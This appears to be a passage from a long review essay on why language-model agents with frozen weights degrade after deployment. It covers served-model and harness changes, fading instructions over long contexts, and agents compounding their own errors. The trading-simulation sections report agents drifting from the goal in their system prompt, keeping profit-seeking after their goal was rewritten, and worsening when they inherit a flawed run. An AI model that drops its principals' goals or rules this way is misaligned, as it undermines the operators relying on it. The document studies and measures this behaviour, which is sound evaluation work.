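# What drift means for language model agents whose weights do not change

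## What stays fixed and what can change in a language model agent

A language model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a customer database and reading the results. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An agent that does well at launch can do worse a few months later even though nobody has retrained the model. Engineers and researchers call this drift, and they use the word for several quite different events.

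An online shop's agent might settle 90 of every 100 refund requests correctly in its first month and only 80 three months later, even though the model's weights, the numbers set during training, have not changed. Drift in the broad sense is any sustained change in an agent's behaviour or success rate after deployment, whatever the cause. If the fall lasts, it counts as drift, but the shop still has to find the cause to know what to fix.

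### What frozen weights guarantee

The weights define a function. Its input is the context, meaning the text the model reads when it produces its next output, cut into word fragments called tokens. Its output is a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v | x) = exp(z_v(x) / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u(x) / T)

Here x is the context, v is a candidate for the next token, the sum runs over all tokens u, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The software draws one token, adds it to the context and repeats. If the weights are frozen and the arithmetic is exact, the same context gives the same scores in June as in March.

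That guarantee covers only the probabilities of outputs, and each output is still drawn at random. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task. It will succeed in three out of three attempts only about 42% of the time. An agent can therefore have a bad week by chance. If the refund shop grades 100 requests in each of the two months, its fall from 90 to 80 is about two standard errors, which suggests a real decline but doesn't establish one.

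The arithmetic is also inexact. Computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 500 prompts under nine configurations. Processing a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the top-ranked token on 1.0% of prompts. Swapping one implementation of attention (the step that relates tokens to one another) for a mathematically equivalent one changed it on 8.0%, at the 16-bit precision common in commercial use. The changes clustered on prompts where two tokens were nearly tied. An agent may write thousands of tokens in a run, and each token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so a single changed token can make two runs from the same start end very differently. But there is no obvious reason why these changes should hurt more often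 than they help, so rounding is a much weaker explanation for a success rate that falls and stays down than for differences between runs.

### Six inputs to observed success

The number on the shop's dashboard depends on much more than the weights:

observed success = F(served model, harness, context and memory, tools and data, tasks and users, grader)

The served model is the combination of weights, numerical precision, hardware, sampling settings and routing that produces the responses users receive. An organization controls all of these when it runs an open model on its own machines, but very little when it rents a model. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, points out that a renter calls an identifier while the provider trains, serves and retires whatever model is behind it. The served model can change even if the provider promises fixed weights. Anthropic documents one of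 its model identifiers as a fixed snapshot but treats the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic as changeable, according to Huang (2026) in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Huang found that one measured bias roughly halved in seven weeks under that identifier. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that outside observers cannot tell directly whether such a change comes from the model or from its deployment.

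The harness is the software around the model: the system prompt (standing instructions that come before any user's message), the tool definitions, the memory, and the rules for trimming the context. Anyone who tests an agent also tests its harness, or in Anthropic's words, "we're evaluating the harness and the model working together". Harnesses can be large. Huang intercepted what Anthropic's command-line client sends along with a user's question and found a system prompt of 17,766 characters and declarations of 30 tools. Developers who write their own harness decide when it changes, whereas a bought harness changes with the vendor's releases.

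Nobody fully controls the context. The harness selects and trims it, users write part of it, tools return part of it, and much of the rest is the agent's own earlier output. Many agents also have a memory store, where they save text in one session to read in later ones. The context is therefore unusual among the six because it is an input to every step and partly a product of earlier steps.

Tools and data are the databases, web pages and outside services that the agent reads and acts on. The shop owns its order records and the courier owns the parcel-tracking service, and either can rename a field at any time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) identifies changing tool interfaces as a main source of trouble for agents, and adds that an agent's own actions can change its surroundings and create feedback loops. For example, a refund agent that writes notes into customer records will later read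 those notes.

Tasks are the requests the agent receives, and users are the people who send them. The task mix is the proportion of each kind of request. Customers control it, though the shop can change it unintentionally, for instance by launching a new product.

The grader, which may be a software test, a person, or another model, judges whether the agent succeeded. It is easy to overlook because it is outside the agent, but changing it can change the reported score. A grader can also be wrong from the start. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that marked its model Opus 4.5 as failing, although the model had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected answer. Human graders revise their standards as they read more outputs, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls "criteria drift". Model graders have the same problems as any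 other served model. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the evaluator. In June, the effect was exactly zero in all eight runs, under the same protocol and the same dated model name.

So frozen weights hold down one part of one input. The other five, and the rest of the first, are free to move.

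### Two clocks

Time for an agent can be measured as depth or as calendar time. A run is one attempt at one task, and depth is how far the agent has got into it, counted in steps or tokens. Depth resets to zero with each new run, while calendar time continues across runs. A memory store carries effects from one run to the next, and the natural unit for measuring them is the session. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) benchmarks agents over 50 to 200 sessions and treats their decline separately from losses within a single conversation.

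Scores can fall along one clock without changing along the other. Suppose the shop scores single steps instead of whole requests and compares two agents. The figures are invented.

| Agent and month | Steps 1–50 correct | Later steps correct | Later steps as a share of all steps | All steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at launch | 95% | 70% | 20% | 90% |
| A, three months later | 95% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
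| B, at launch | 90% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| B, three months later | 80% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The last column, the one a manager is most likely to see, is identical for both agents. Agent A performs as well at step 10, and as poorly at step 100, as it did at launch. But its runs have grown from a little over 60 steps to 125, perhaps because customers bring harder cases or because a new harness allows more steps, so more of its work now falls in the later steps, where it was always weak. Agent B's performance doesn't drop as a run gets longer, but it has become worse at every step, so something in the served model, the tools, the tasks or another input must have changed between the two dates. Splitting long jobs into shorter runs might well fix A's problem but wouldn't help B.

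A low score late in a run (the third column) does not by itself prove that depth caused it, because only long tasks reach step 51, and those tasks may be harder from their first step.

### New inputs and new right answers

Over time, the shop can change in two ways that look the same on a dashboard. In April it starts selling to businesses, and many more requests involve tax invoices, which the agent has always handled badly. The agent treats each kind of request as it did in March, but its average score drops because the mix of requests has changed. In May the shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14. When a customer writes on day 20 with the same message another customer sent in March, the agent gives the same answer, which is now wrong because the agent has not adjusted to the new policy.

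Researchers in machine learning had a vocabulary for this before anyone deployed language model agents. Write x for an input and y for its right answer. The joint distribution of the two then splits into a product:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

*Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) uses "virtual drift" for a change in P(x) alone, the inputs that arrive, and "real concept drift" for a change in P(y | x), the right answer to a given input. The standard example of virtual drift, in *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015), is a business that makes predictions from its customers' social and economic circumstances while its customer base changes. Other papers merge the two kinds. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) counts any change in the joint distribution as concept drift, and *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) likewise groups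 unfamiliar inputs with shifting task requirements. Merging them is unhelpful to anyone who has to repair an agent, because the agent needs more competence to handle unfamiliar inputs, but when a rule changes, someone has to tell it the new rule.

With an agent, the boundary also depends on what the harness puts in the context. If the agent looks up the current refund policy before each reply, the policy is part of x. The May change then alters the input, and a model with frozen weights can read "14 days" and answer accordingly. If the 30-day rule is in a system prompt written in March, the model has no information about the change. The grader's answer key needs the same update, because a key with the 30-day rule will pass the outdated agent and fail the correct one.

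### One word for different events

Published work uses "drift" for changes over calendar time, changes with depth in the context, and sometimes changes that follow neither. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of the same named services, which is a change over calendar time, and the weights may well have changed too. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) is about agents whose behaviour departs from the system prompt over a long context, which is a change with depth. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) also work with depth in *Drift No More?*. They define "context drift" as the turn-by-turn gap between a model's next-token probabilities and those of a reference model, and this gap levelled off in their conversations. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026), "constraint drift" means that a safety rule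 loses force as several agents pass work along.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures drift as the rate of degraded tool use with biased memories minus the rate with neutral ones, so drift in this sense doesn't require any time to pass. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) covers the deliberate replacement of one model by another, and counts a difference as "identity drift" only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same setup. Facchini sorts changes by what the model's name refers to. A change is "version drift" if the provider serves the same model differently, and "product drift" if the provider replaces or removes the model.

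These are all reasonable things to study, but a result about one is not evidence about another. For example, even if divergence levels off within a conversation, the refund shop can't infer from this whether June will be worse than March.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives the broadest account of drift and the most alarming numbers. It defines agent drift as the "progressive degradation of agent behavior, decision quality, and inter-agent coherence" over extended interactions, and gives task success rates of 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones. Both rates come from a simulation, and Rath reports no runs of real models. The simulation covered 847 workflows (412 in office automation, 289 in financial analysis and 146 in compliance monitoring). It imitated the design patterns of LangGraph, a software framework for building agents, and the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4,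 Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The correct answers came from the simulation's own parameters.

Rath labels the performance figures "projected", and the p-values below 0.001 describe the simulator. But the limitations section mentions "observation windows" of 18 months and data from financial services, as if someone had observed working agents for that long.

The comparison has another weakness, which would remain even with real data. The two success rates compare systems that score below 0.70 on Rath's Agent Stability Index with systems that score above 0.85, rather than systems before and after drift. The index is a weighted average of twelve measures, including how often a human has to step in. Rath reports, as a consequence of drift, that humans step in 0.98 times per task in the low-scoring group and 0.31 times in the high-scoring group, but some of that difference arises because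 the index used to form the groups already counts human interventions.

Rath also conflates the number of interactions with calendar time, reporting a median of 127 interactions per workflow and giving the simulated histories a length of 3 to 18 months. A busy agent could get through 127 interactions in an afternoon, when a supplier is unlikely to change an interface and the customer base will not shift.

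Rath gives three explanations for the decline. Old material fills the context and crowds out what matters, inputs move further from the model's training data, and the agent's outputs return as its inputs, so that small errors and habits compound. The first and third act through the context, while the second comes from changes in tasks and users. Two experiments could help separate them. Emptying the context should reduce clutter and copied errors, at least until it fills up again, but should leave unfamiliar inputs as hard as before. Replacing the agent's past mistakes with correct steps of the same length should help only against copying. Rath makes neither comparison, and concedes that the causal mechanisms "remain partially speculative". In Rath's simulation, reminding the agents of examples from their first interactions cut drift by 70.4%, but this doesn't show which explanation is right,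 because a simulated remedy can only confirm a mechanism that was built into the simulation.

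## Whether instructions lose force as the context grows

Rath's first explanation for drift was that old material fills the context and crowds out relevant information. In the refund shop, the agent would obey a rule in its system prompt, such as "never promise a payment date", at step 5 and break it at step 100, even though nobody has changed the prompt. Other researchers have tested versions of this idea on real models.

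### How an early instruction can lose attention

Nearly all language models are transformers, which connect tokens through attention. For each new token, a component called an attention head scores every token already in the context, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes in information from each token in proportion to its weight. Because the weights must add up to 1, every token that joins the context competes with the instruction. If a head spread its attention evenly, an instruction of P tokens followed by t further tokens would get a share of

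P / (P + t)

If attention were spread evenly across the context, a 500-token system prompt would receive half of it after another 500 tokens, and 5% after 9,500. But trained attention heads don't spread it evenly, and a distant token can still get a large weight if its score is high enough. Instructions might therefore be expected to fade as the context grows, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

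Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of a chatbot each its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French," and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. For each round, they then replaced the user's message with a fixed probe question and scored the new answer with a short program, such as one that detects French. Across 200 conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less as the rounds went on. It also gradually took up the other chatbot's instructions, which it had never seen. Imitation of the text in its context seems a likelier cause of this than fading attention to its own prompt, which can't fully explain it.

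They then tracked how much attention went to the system prompt in one attention head of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention were simply diluted evenly across the context, the share would fall smoothly with every token, whoever wrote it, so the simple formula does not fit this result. Li and colleagues concede that they had observed "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and attention decay. Forcing more attention onto the system prompt improved obedience. Repeating the prompt before user messages also improved it, and worked better late in a conversation. However, extra emphasis can help whatever made the model neglect an instruction, so these improvements do not show that attention decay causes drift. Two years later, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still describes attention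 decay as a hypothesised contributor.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, came closer to a causal test, though in models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same text, and measured how much the model's internal states differed as the text grew. Because the added text was identical, any remaining difference had to come from the prompts. In the deeper layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as t^−α, where t is the length of the shared text and α is between 0.55 and 0.7. At that rate, making the text ten times longer leaves between 20% and 28% of the difference.

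Xiang then raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by just enough to offset uniform dilution. In a model with 160 million parameters, this cut α in the last layer from 0.65 to 0.25, while an equally strong boost to a stretch of later text cut it only to 0.53. So lost attention causes fading, at least in a very small model. The boost also made the model worse at predicting text.

A model can keep an internal trace of the prompt without obeying it, but Xiang also has some evidence on behaviour. In a model with half a billion parameters, a half-strength boost raised the share of outputs that stayed in French, as the system prompt required, from 31% to 94%. In eight-turn conversations with a larger model, boosts raised the share that stayed in French throughout from 78% to between 84% and 91%. Xiang treats this second result as only a trend because there were just 32 conversations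 per condition.

Attention weights are a poor measure of what a model retains, because trained models put much of their attention on a few tokens, such as the first, that carry no information specific to the prompt. This weakens the evidence from Li and colleagues' single head. It also weakens the proposal in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) to use average last-layer attention to the prompt as a continuous signal that a model is losing its instructions.

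### Instructions that are missing and instructions that are ignored

All of this assumes that the instruction is still in the context, and it may not be. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the harness may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. If the rule is lost in the process, the model cannot follow it, however well it attends to the remaining text. A harness can exempt the system prompt from trimming, but a rule that a customer stated at turn 3, or that the agent read in a policy file, is unprotected unless someone designs the harness to keep it.

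Writers can easily confuse an instruction that was cut from the context with one that is still there but neglected. Anand (2026), in *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules*, describes rules "pushed right out of active memory" and then blames diluted attention, without data on either. The distinction matters when choosing a fix, because a larger context window lets the harness keep messages it would otherwise have cut, but also lets more text accumulate around an instruction the model already neglects.

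*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) tested 11 models in simulated conversations of 50 turns. When the user stated a single rule at turn 1, accuracy fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it fell by at most 12%. Trimming could account for some of the decline, because the researchers dropped the oldest messages whenever a conversation exceeded a model's limit, and the rule was in the first message. But accuracy still fell by 27% in another setting, where every active rule had appeared within the previous 15 turns and so should not have been trimmed. Rules could accumulate in that setting, though, which may have made the later turns harder.

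In their most informative setting, they replaced the rule with a new one every five or ten turns. Each replacement brought accuracy back to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. Accuracy then fell faster than it had at the start. The models could still follow a rule they had just read after forty turns of accumulated text, and the drop in accuracy came from the turns that followed the rule.

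Models can also fail to follow an instruction that is repeated in every input. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for every response to begin with the letter r. An ordinary system and one that adds the instruction to each input both comply at turn 1 and fail at turn 4. By turn 10, only the second system complies again. This is a single conversation, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

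### Eight formatting rules at six depths

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials of tool-using agents, covering 12 models from eight providers. Each trial is a scripted debugging session with made-up logs. At turn 2, the agent reads a policy file containing eight formatting rules, of which three require something in every response and five forbid something. The session continues, mostly with messages asking the agent to carry on, until the user requests a detailed incident report at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25. A program then checks the report by matching text, without a model as judge.

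Gamage ran the sessions in three arms. In the plain arm, the agent had only the three tools it needed. A second arm added definitions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. The padding arm instead added 20 definitions with the same structure and roughly the same length, but with neutral content about monitoring. Most combinations of model, arm and depth had 30 trials.

The abstract reports that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with requirements held at 100%. These figures come from one model, Mistral Large 3, in the plain arm. The fall is also for one prohibition, the ban on bullet points. The full set of rules looks like this, as the percentage of reports that complied:

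| Rule (Mistral Large 3, plain arm) | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required: end with an audit tag | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Required: begin with "STATUS:" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Required: include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Forbidden: bullet points | 73 | 33 | 20 |
| Forbidden: code blocks | 100 | 77 | 53 |
| Forbidden: headers | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| Forbidden: first person | 100 | 100 | 97 |
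| Forbidden: the word "however" | 100 | 97 | 100 |

Two of the prohibitions failed, one weakened, and two held. A writer would naturally use bullet points and code blocks in an incident report, but can easily write one without "however". The table is therefore weak evidence that prohibitions fail in general. It fits better with the narrower idea that a prohibition fails when it forbids something the model would otherwise have done.

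Results for the other models were mixed. Google's Gemma 4 31B never broke a rule in the plain arm, and broke one only twice in 185 trials with the cloud tools. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 fell from 60% to 10% compliance with the bullet-point rule between turns 5 and 25, but it also left out the required audit tag in more than half of its reports at every depth. Nvidia's Nemotron got better at some requirements as the session went on. It included the incident number in 37% of reports at turn 5 and in all of them at turn 25.

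For the other eight models, Gamage reports only the share of trials with at least one broken rule. In the plain arm, that share rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 for Llama 3.3 70B. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial at every depth, so this measure could not show any decline.

The abstract gives a p-value below 10⁻³³ for Mistral's decline, but that figure comes from a test of whether Mistral breaks prohibitions more often than requirements overall. The test of whether the gap widens with depth gives a p-value of 0.040. The decline on bullet points is still very probably real, since a drop from 73% to 33% with 30 trials at each depth is more than three standard errors, but it is much less certain than the abstract suggests.

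The rules also arrived in a file, though the abstract describes them as system-prompt instructions, and models may well give a file less authority than a system prompt. Gamage writes that restating the rules in time restores compliance, but none of the three arms includes a restatement.

### Length or content

Gamage's explanation is dilution, meaning that the policy file gets less attention as tokens accumulate. But Gamage did not measure attention, because commercial providers don't expose it, and calls the explanation a hypothesis in the paper's limitations section. The padding arm is the closest thing to a test, but it covers only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Neither model has a rule-by-rule record, so the padding arm does not explain the decline in Mistral.

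The padding results also count against the simplest form of dilution, in which length alone weakens the rules. In Llama, adding neutral definitions reproduced none of the harm done by the cloud-tool definitions, and in Gemini it reproduced 38%. The neutral definitions were longer, averaging 620 tokens each against 482, so they should have done at least as much harm if length alone were responsible.

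Mistral's results with and without the cloud tools support the same conclusion. At turn 5, the tools' extra 10,000 tokens cut its compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50%. But at turn 16 compliance was 43% with the extra tokens and 33% without them, a difference that chance could easily produce, and at turn 25 it was 20% in both cases. Gamage reports that, across trials, token count predicts failure and turn number adds nothing to the prediction. However, turns and tokens mostly grow together in these sessions, and other experiments separate them better.

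A more plausible version of the idea is that some text draws more attention away from the instructions than other text. Twenty cloud tools are more relevant to a debugging agent than filler is. Xiang found something similar in small trained models, where the prompt's trace faded more slowly when it was followed by sentences in random order than by coherent text. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives the model relevant recent material to attend to, which displaces the prompt, but this too is untested.

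Gamage acknowledges a rival explanation. The agent's own responses stay in its context, so a prohibited bullet list at turn 10 can serve as an example at turn 16, and so can a correct "STATUS:" header that meets a requirement. Copying these examples could produce much of the difference between prohibitions and requirements without any loss of attention.

### Rules that a model can repeat but does not follow

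If a model lost access to an instruction, it should be unable to state it. Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each conversation, the user sets one lasting rule, such as a fixed format or a price limit, and then asks related questions that never mention it. At turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, they scored the model's answer to the next question. When an answer failed, they copied the conversation up to that point and, in the copy, asked the model to list its active instructions.

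On average, the models hardly declined, giving a satisfactory answer that also followed the rule 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. The clear exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which started far behind the others and fell from 64% to 54%. These results are closer to the levelling-off that Dongre and colleagues found than to steady decay.

Twelve turns is short for an agent, and there is less evidence from longer conversations. In a pilot with 40 scenarios, GPT-5.4 fell from 96% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50, Gemini from 54% to 32.5%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 100% to 95%. A separate check of six models, excluding Gemini, used 12 scenarios with numerical, format or logical rules. The models complied in 94.4% of cases at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50, a difference of three answers out of 72. GPT-5.4 didn't decline in that check.

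The main finding is that the model could still state the rule in 70 of the 79 failures in the core test (88.6%). Gemini accounts for 47 of the failures, but without it the share is still 84.4%. If this is right, storing the rule and retrieving it will not be enough to prevent such failures, because the model can usually still state it.

The exact percentage is uncertain because the scoring fails answers that follow the rule but handle the user's question badly, so some of the 70 may not have broken any rule. A smaller audit in the same paper also conflicts with the main one. In ten conversations with each model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated the rule once and Gemini never did, but Claude often followed a rule it had not stated. In at least one case, it refused to reveal the instruction. Asking a model to recite a rule is therefore an imperfect test of whether the model can access it.

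Some failures also have little to do with instructions losing force. In the check that excluded Gemini, the models could state every numerical rule at turn 50 but obeyed only 79.2% of them, and all five failures involved counting something within the response. A model may break such a rule because it miscounts its own words, even if the instruction has lost none of its force.

Restating the rule at turn 12 raised Gemini from 54% to 65.6%, about its level at turn 3, and Claude from 88% to 92%. The reminder seems to have reversed Gemini's decline over the conversation without fixing the weakness it had from the start.

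These are the newest models with results of this kind, and their makers have since released stronger ones. On this evidence, a capable recent model will probably keep a single simple rule over a dozen turns, but is less certain to keep it over fifty. Several rules at once are harder to keep. In SEQUOR, accuracy fell by 38% over 50 turns when the user gave three rules at the start, and by 63% when the user added them one at a time.

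### The depth probe

A developer can directly measure whether a particular agent loses its instructions by extending the method that Li and colleagues used. The shop takes a recorded run, makes copies that stop at steps 5, 20, 50 and 100, and ends each copy with the same customer message, tempting the agent to promise a payment date. It discards each answer after scoring it, so that no probe affects another. The message is the same in every copy, so harder tasks late in a run can't explain a lower score. The shop also sends all the probes on the same day, in random order, which makes changes in the served model or the tools an unlikely explanation.

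Three comparisons help to interpret the curve. First, the shop sends the same probe message in a fresh context that contains only the system prompt. Second, it pads the fresh context to the length of the step-100 copy and sends the message again, once with neutral text as the padding and, given Gamage's results, once with realistic shop text. Third, it returns to the step-100 copy and restates the rule just before the message.

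| Check | Rule present but losing force | Rule removed by trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Saved input at step 100 | Contains the rule | Lacks the rule |
| Same probe at greater depths | Compliance declines, often gradually | Compliance drops where the rule disappears |
| Fresh context | Compliance recovers | Compliance recovers |
| Rule restated at step 100 | Compliance recovers | Compliance recovers |

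Restarting the session or restating the rule fixes both failures, so the shop can reliably tell them apart only by checking the saved input. It should do that first, and should read any summary in full, because a summary can mention a rule's topic without keeping the instruction (for example, "discussed payment dates").

If neutral padding lowers compliance as much as the real history does, length is enough to explain the decline. If only realistic padding does, its content is competing with the rule. If neither does, something specific to the recorded run is responsible, possibly the agent's own earlier mistakes. If the agent still breaks the rule right after a reminder, it may be unable to follow the rule.

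With 30 probes per depth, as in most of Gamage's trials, a test will usually detect a fall from 90% to 60%, but detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 75%, takes about 100 per depth.

The last step is to repeat everything some weeks later with the same saved runs. If instructions are losing force with depth, the curve should look the same on both dates, with compliance high in a fresh context, lower deep in a run, and high again after a restart. If the fresh-context score has fallen too, something else has changed. Even if the curve stays the same, the average compliance shown on a dashboard can fall because runs have become longer, as happened with agent A's score.

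## How an agent's earlier actions and errors shape its later ones

Suppose the refund agent promises a payment date at step 100, although the rule against it is still in the context and the agent can recite it. The agent may be copying a promise it made at step 40, as Gamage's rival explanation would suggest, because language models are trained to predict how a text continues. Or the agent may not change during the run. It may get one step in a hundred wrong throughout, and a long task gives it more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result.

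An agent's failures on long tasks could come from copying its earlier mistakes or from small errors compounding, instead of from its instructions fading. If the agent copies its mistakes, its error rate per step should be higher after flawed work than after the same amount of correct work. If small errors only compound, the error rate per step should stay level, while the share of tasks completed should fall as tasks get longer.

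### Trading agents that keep doing what they did before

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt sets a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owns. In each time step, which stands for one quarter, the agent reads the latest prices and buys or sells stocks. Some stocks serve the goal and others serve a competing one, such as profit, so the agent's purchases show which goal it is pursuing. The drift score compares a test run with a baseline run that has no competing pressure:

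goal drift = (share of budget invested in line with the goal, baseline run) − (same share, test run)

If the agent invests 80% of its budget in line with the goal in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Negative scores count as zero, and the researchers averaged over 20 random seeds. A separate score covers failing to sell stocks that no longer fit the goal.

In the harder tests, the prompt told the agent to pursue profit for a while as a step towards its real goal, and the agent then had to notice when to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. The four models tested date from 2024, so the circumstances in which they drifted are now more useful than their scores. When the prompt stated the goal firmly, emails and news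 articles urging the agent to change course had little effect by themselves. Most of the drift appeared when the agent had to stop what it had been doing. Copying can explain both results, because an agent that repeats its earlier trades keeps pursuing whatever goal those trades served.

Arike and colleagues then tested this by rewriting the history. In one version, they replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. If distance from the system prompt caused the drift, the agents should have drifted as before. Nearly all the scores were much lower and rose only slightly with length, except Claude 3.5 Haiku's score for failing to sell. In another, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's output and the tool results with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies. An agent that only copied would have replied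 with more gibberish, made no trades and received the maximum score.

Arike and colleagues call the random-reply result "only suggestive evidence", since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. It is also weak because the drift score doesn't distinguish an agent that adopts the wrong goal from one that breaks down and stops trading after reading pages of gibberish. The filler result is stronger evidence, but only against token distance as an explanation for drift. It fits Gamage's finding that neutral padding did less harm than relevant tool definitions.

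### Newer models that take over a flawed run

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (March 2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the trading simulation with newer models. They told the agents to maximize profit and had stakeholders press them to care about emissions. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B and the tested versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift.

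The researchers then took one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had each of the other models continue it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal in their own runs, moved further from it. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. A model's good behaviour in its own long runs is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when it takes over work that contains mistakes from a cheaper model or a colleague.

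Some of this inherited drift may come from the portfolio rather than the text. In another takeover experiment, the models put each quarter's new money into the right stocks but kept the old, unsuitable holdings. The score measures what the fund holds, so an agent that is slow to sell unsuitable holdings it inherited can look like one that copies bad trades.

Another experiment in the same paper did not use the weaker model. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to set the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately and Claude's reasoning version usually switched too. The earlier trades had been correct when the agent made them, so an agent's history can outweigh a current instruction at the start of its context even when that history contains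 no mistakes.

The trading experiments used only ten seeds, and the runs varied a lot. Every model in the main takeover test also continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, so the test shows how much reactions to that one bad history vary but leaves open whether another would have the same effect. The results were different in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first while messages urged it to go by medical need. With five seeds, most models recovered after taking over a drifting run, with Qwen3-235B the clear exception. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio. The models tested are about a year old, and the labs have since released stronger ones.

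### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) controlled the history much more tightly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

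A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so one early error did not make every later turn count as a failure. Accuracy per turn still fell as the runs went on.

To find out why, the researchers wrote the model's past answers themselves, made a chosen share of them wrong, and tested the model at turn 100. When all the past answers were correct, smaller models still did worse than on the first turn, which suggests that length alone can lower accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, scored almost perfectly under the same condition. But accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even in the largest models. The histories had the same format and number of turns, so length can't explain this decline. This is the cleanest evidence that errors in a model's own record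 cause further errors, although the task is far simpler than most agents' work.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards for correct answers may have weakened the models' habit of continuing a pattern. They also noticed that the models never referred back to earlier answers in their reasoning. A refund agent often has to use its earlier work, so earlier errors may still lower its accuracy.

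Evidence from realistic tasks is less direct. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that this pattern appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game). Nobody reran those failures with a corrected history, so some of the agents may have repeated a mistake because they couldn't do the task.

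*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small models often repeat a call they have just seen fail. It also cites a model by Yang, fitted to the software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which a retry has 7.1 times the error rate if the failed attempt is still in the context. Clearing the context avoids this but also discards what the agent learned from the failure. Larger models may also be affected. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spatial puzzles, 50 attempts at each, with and without earlier wrong answers in the context. Accuracy under the two conditions had a correlation of only 0.52 across puzzles, so doing well on a puzzle with a clean context did not guarantee doing well after errors.

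### Getting lost in conversation

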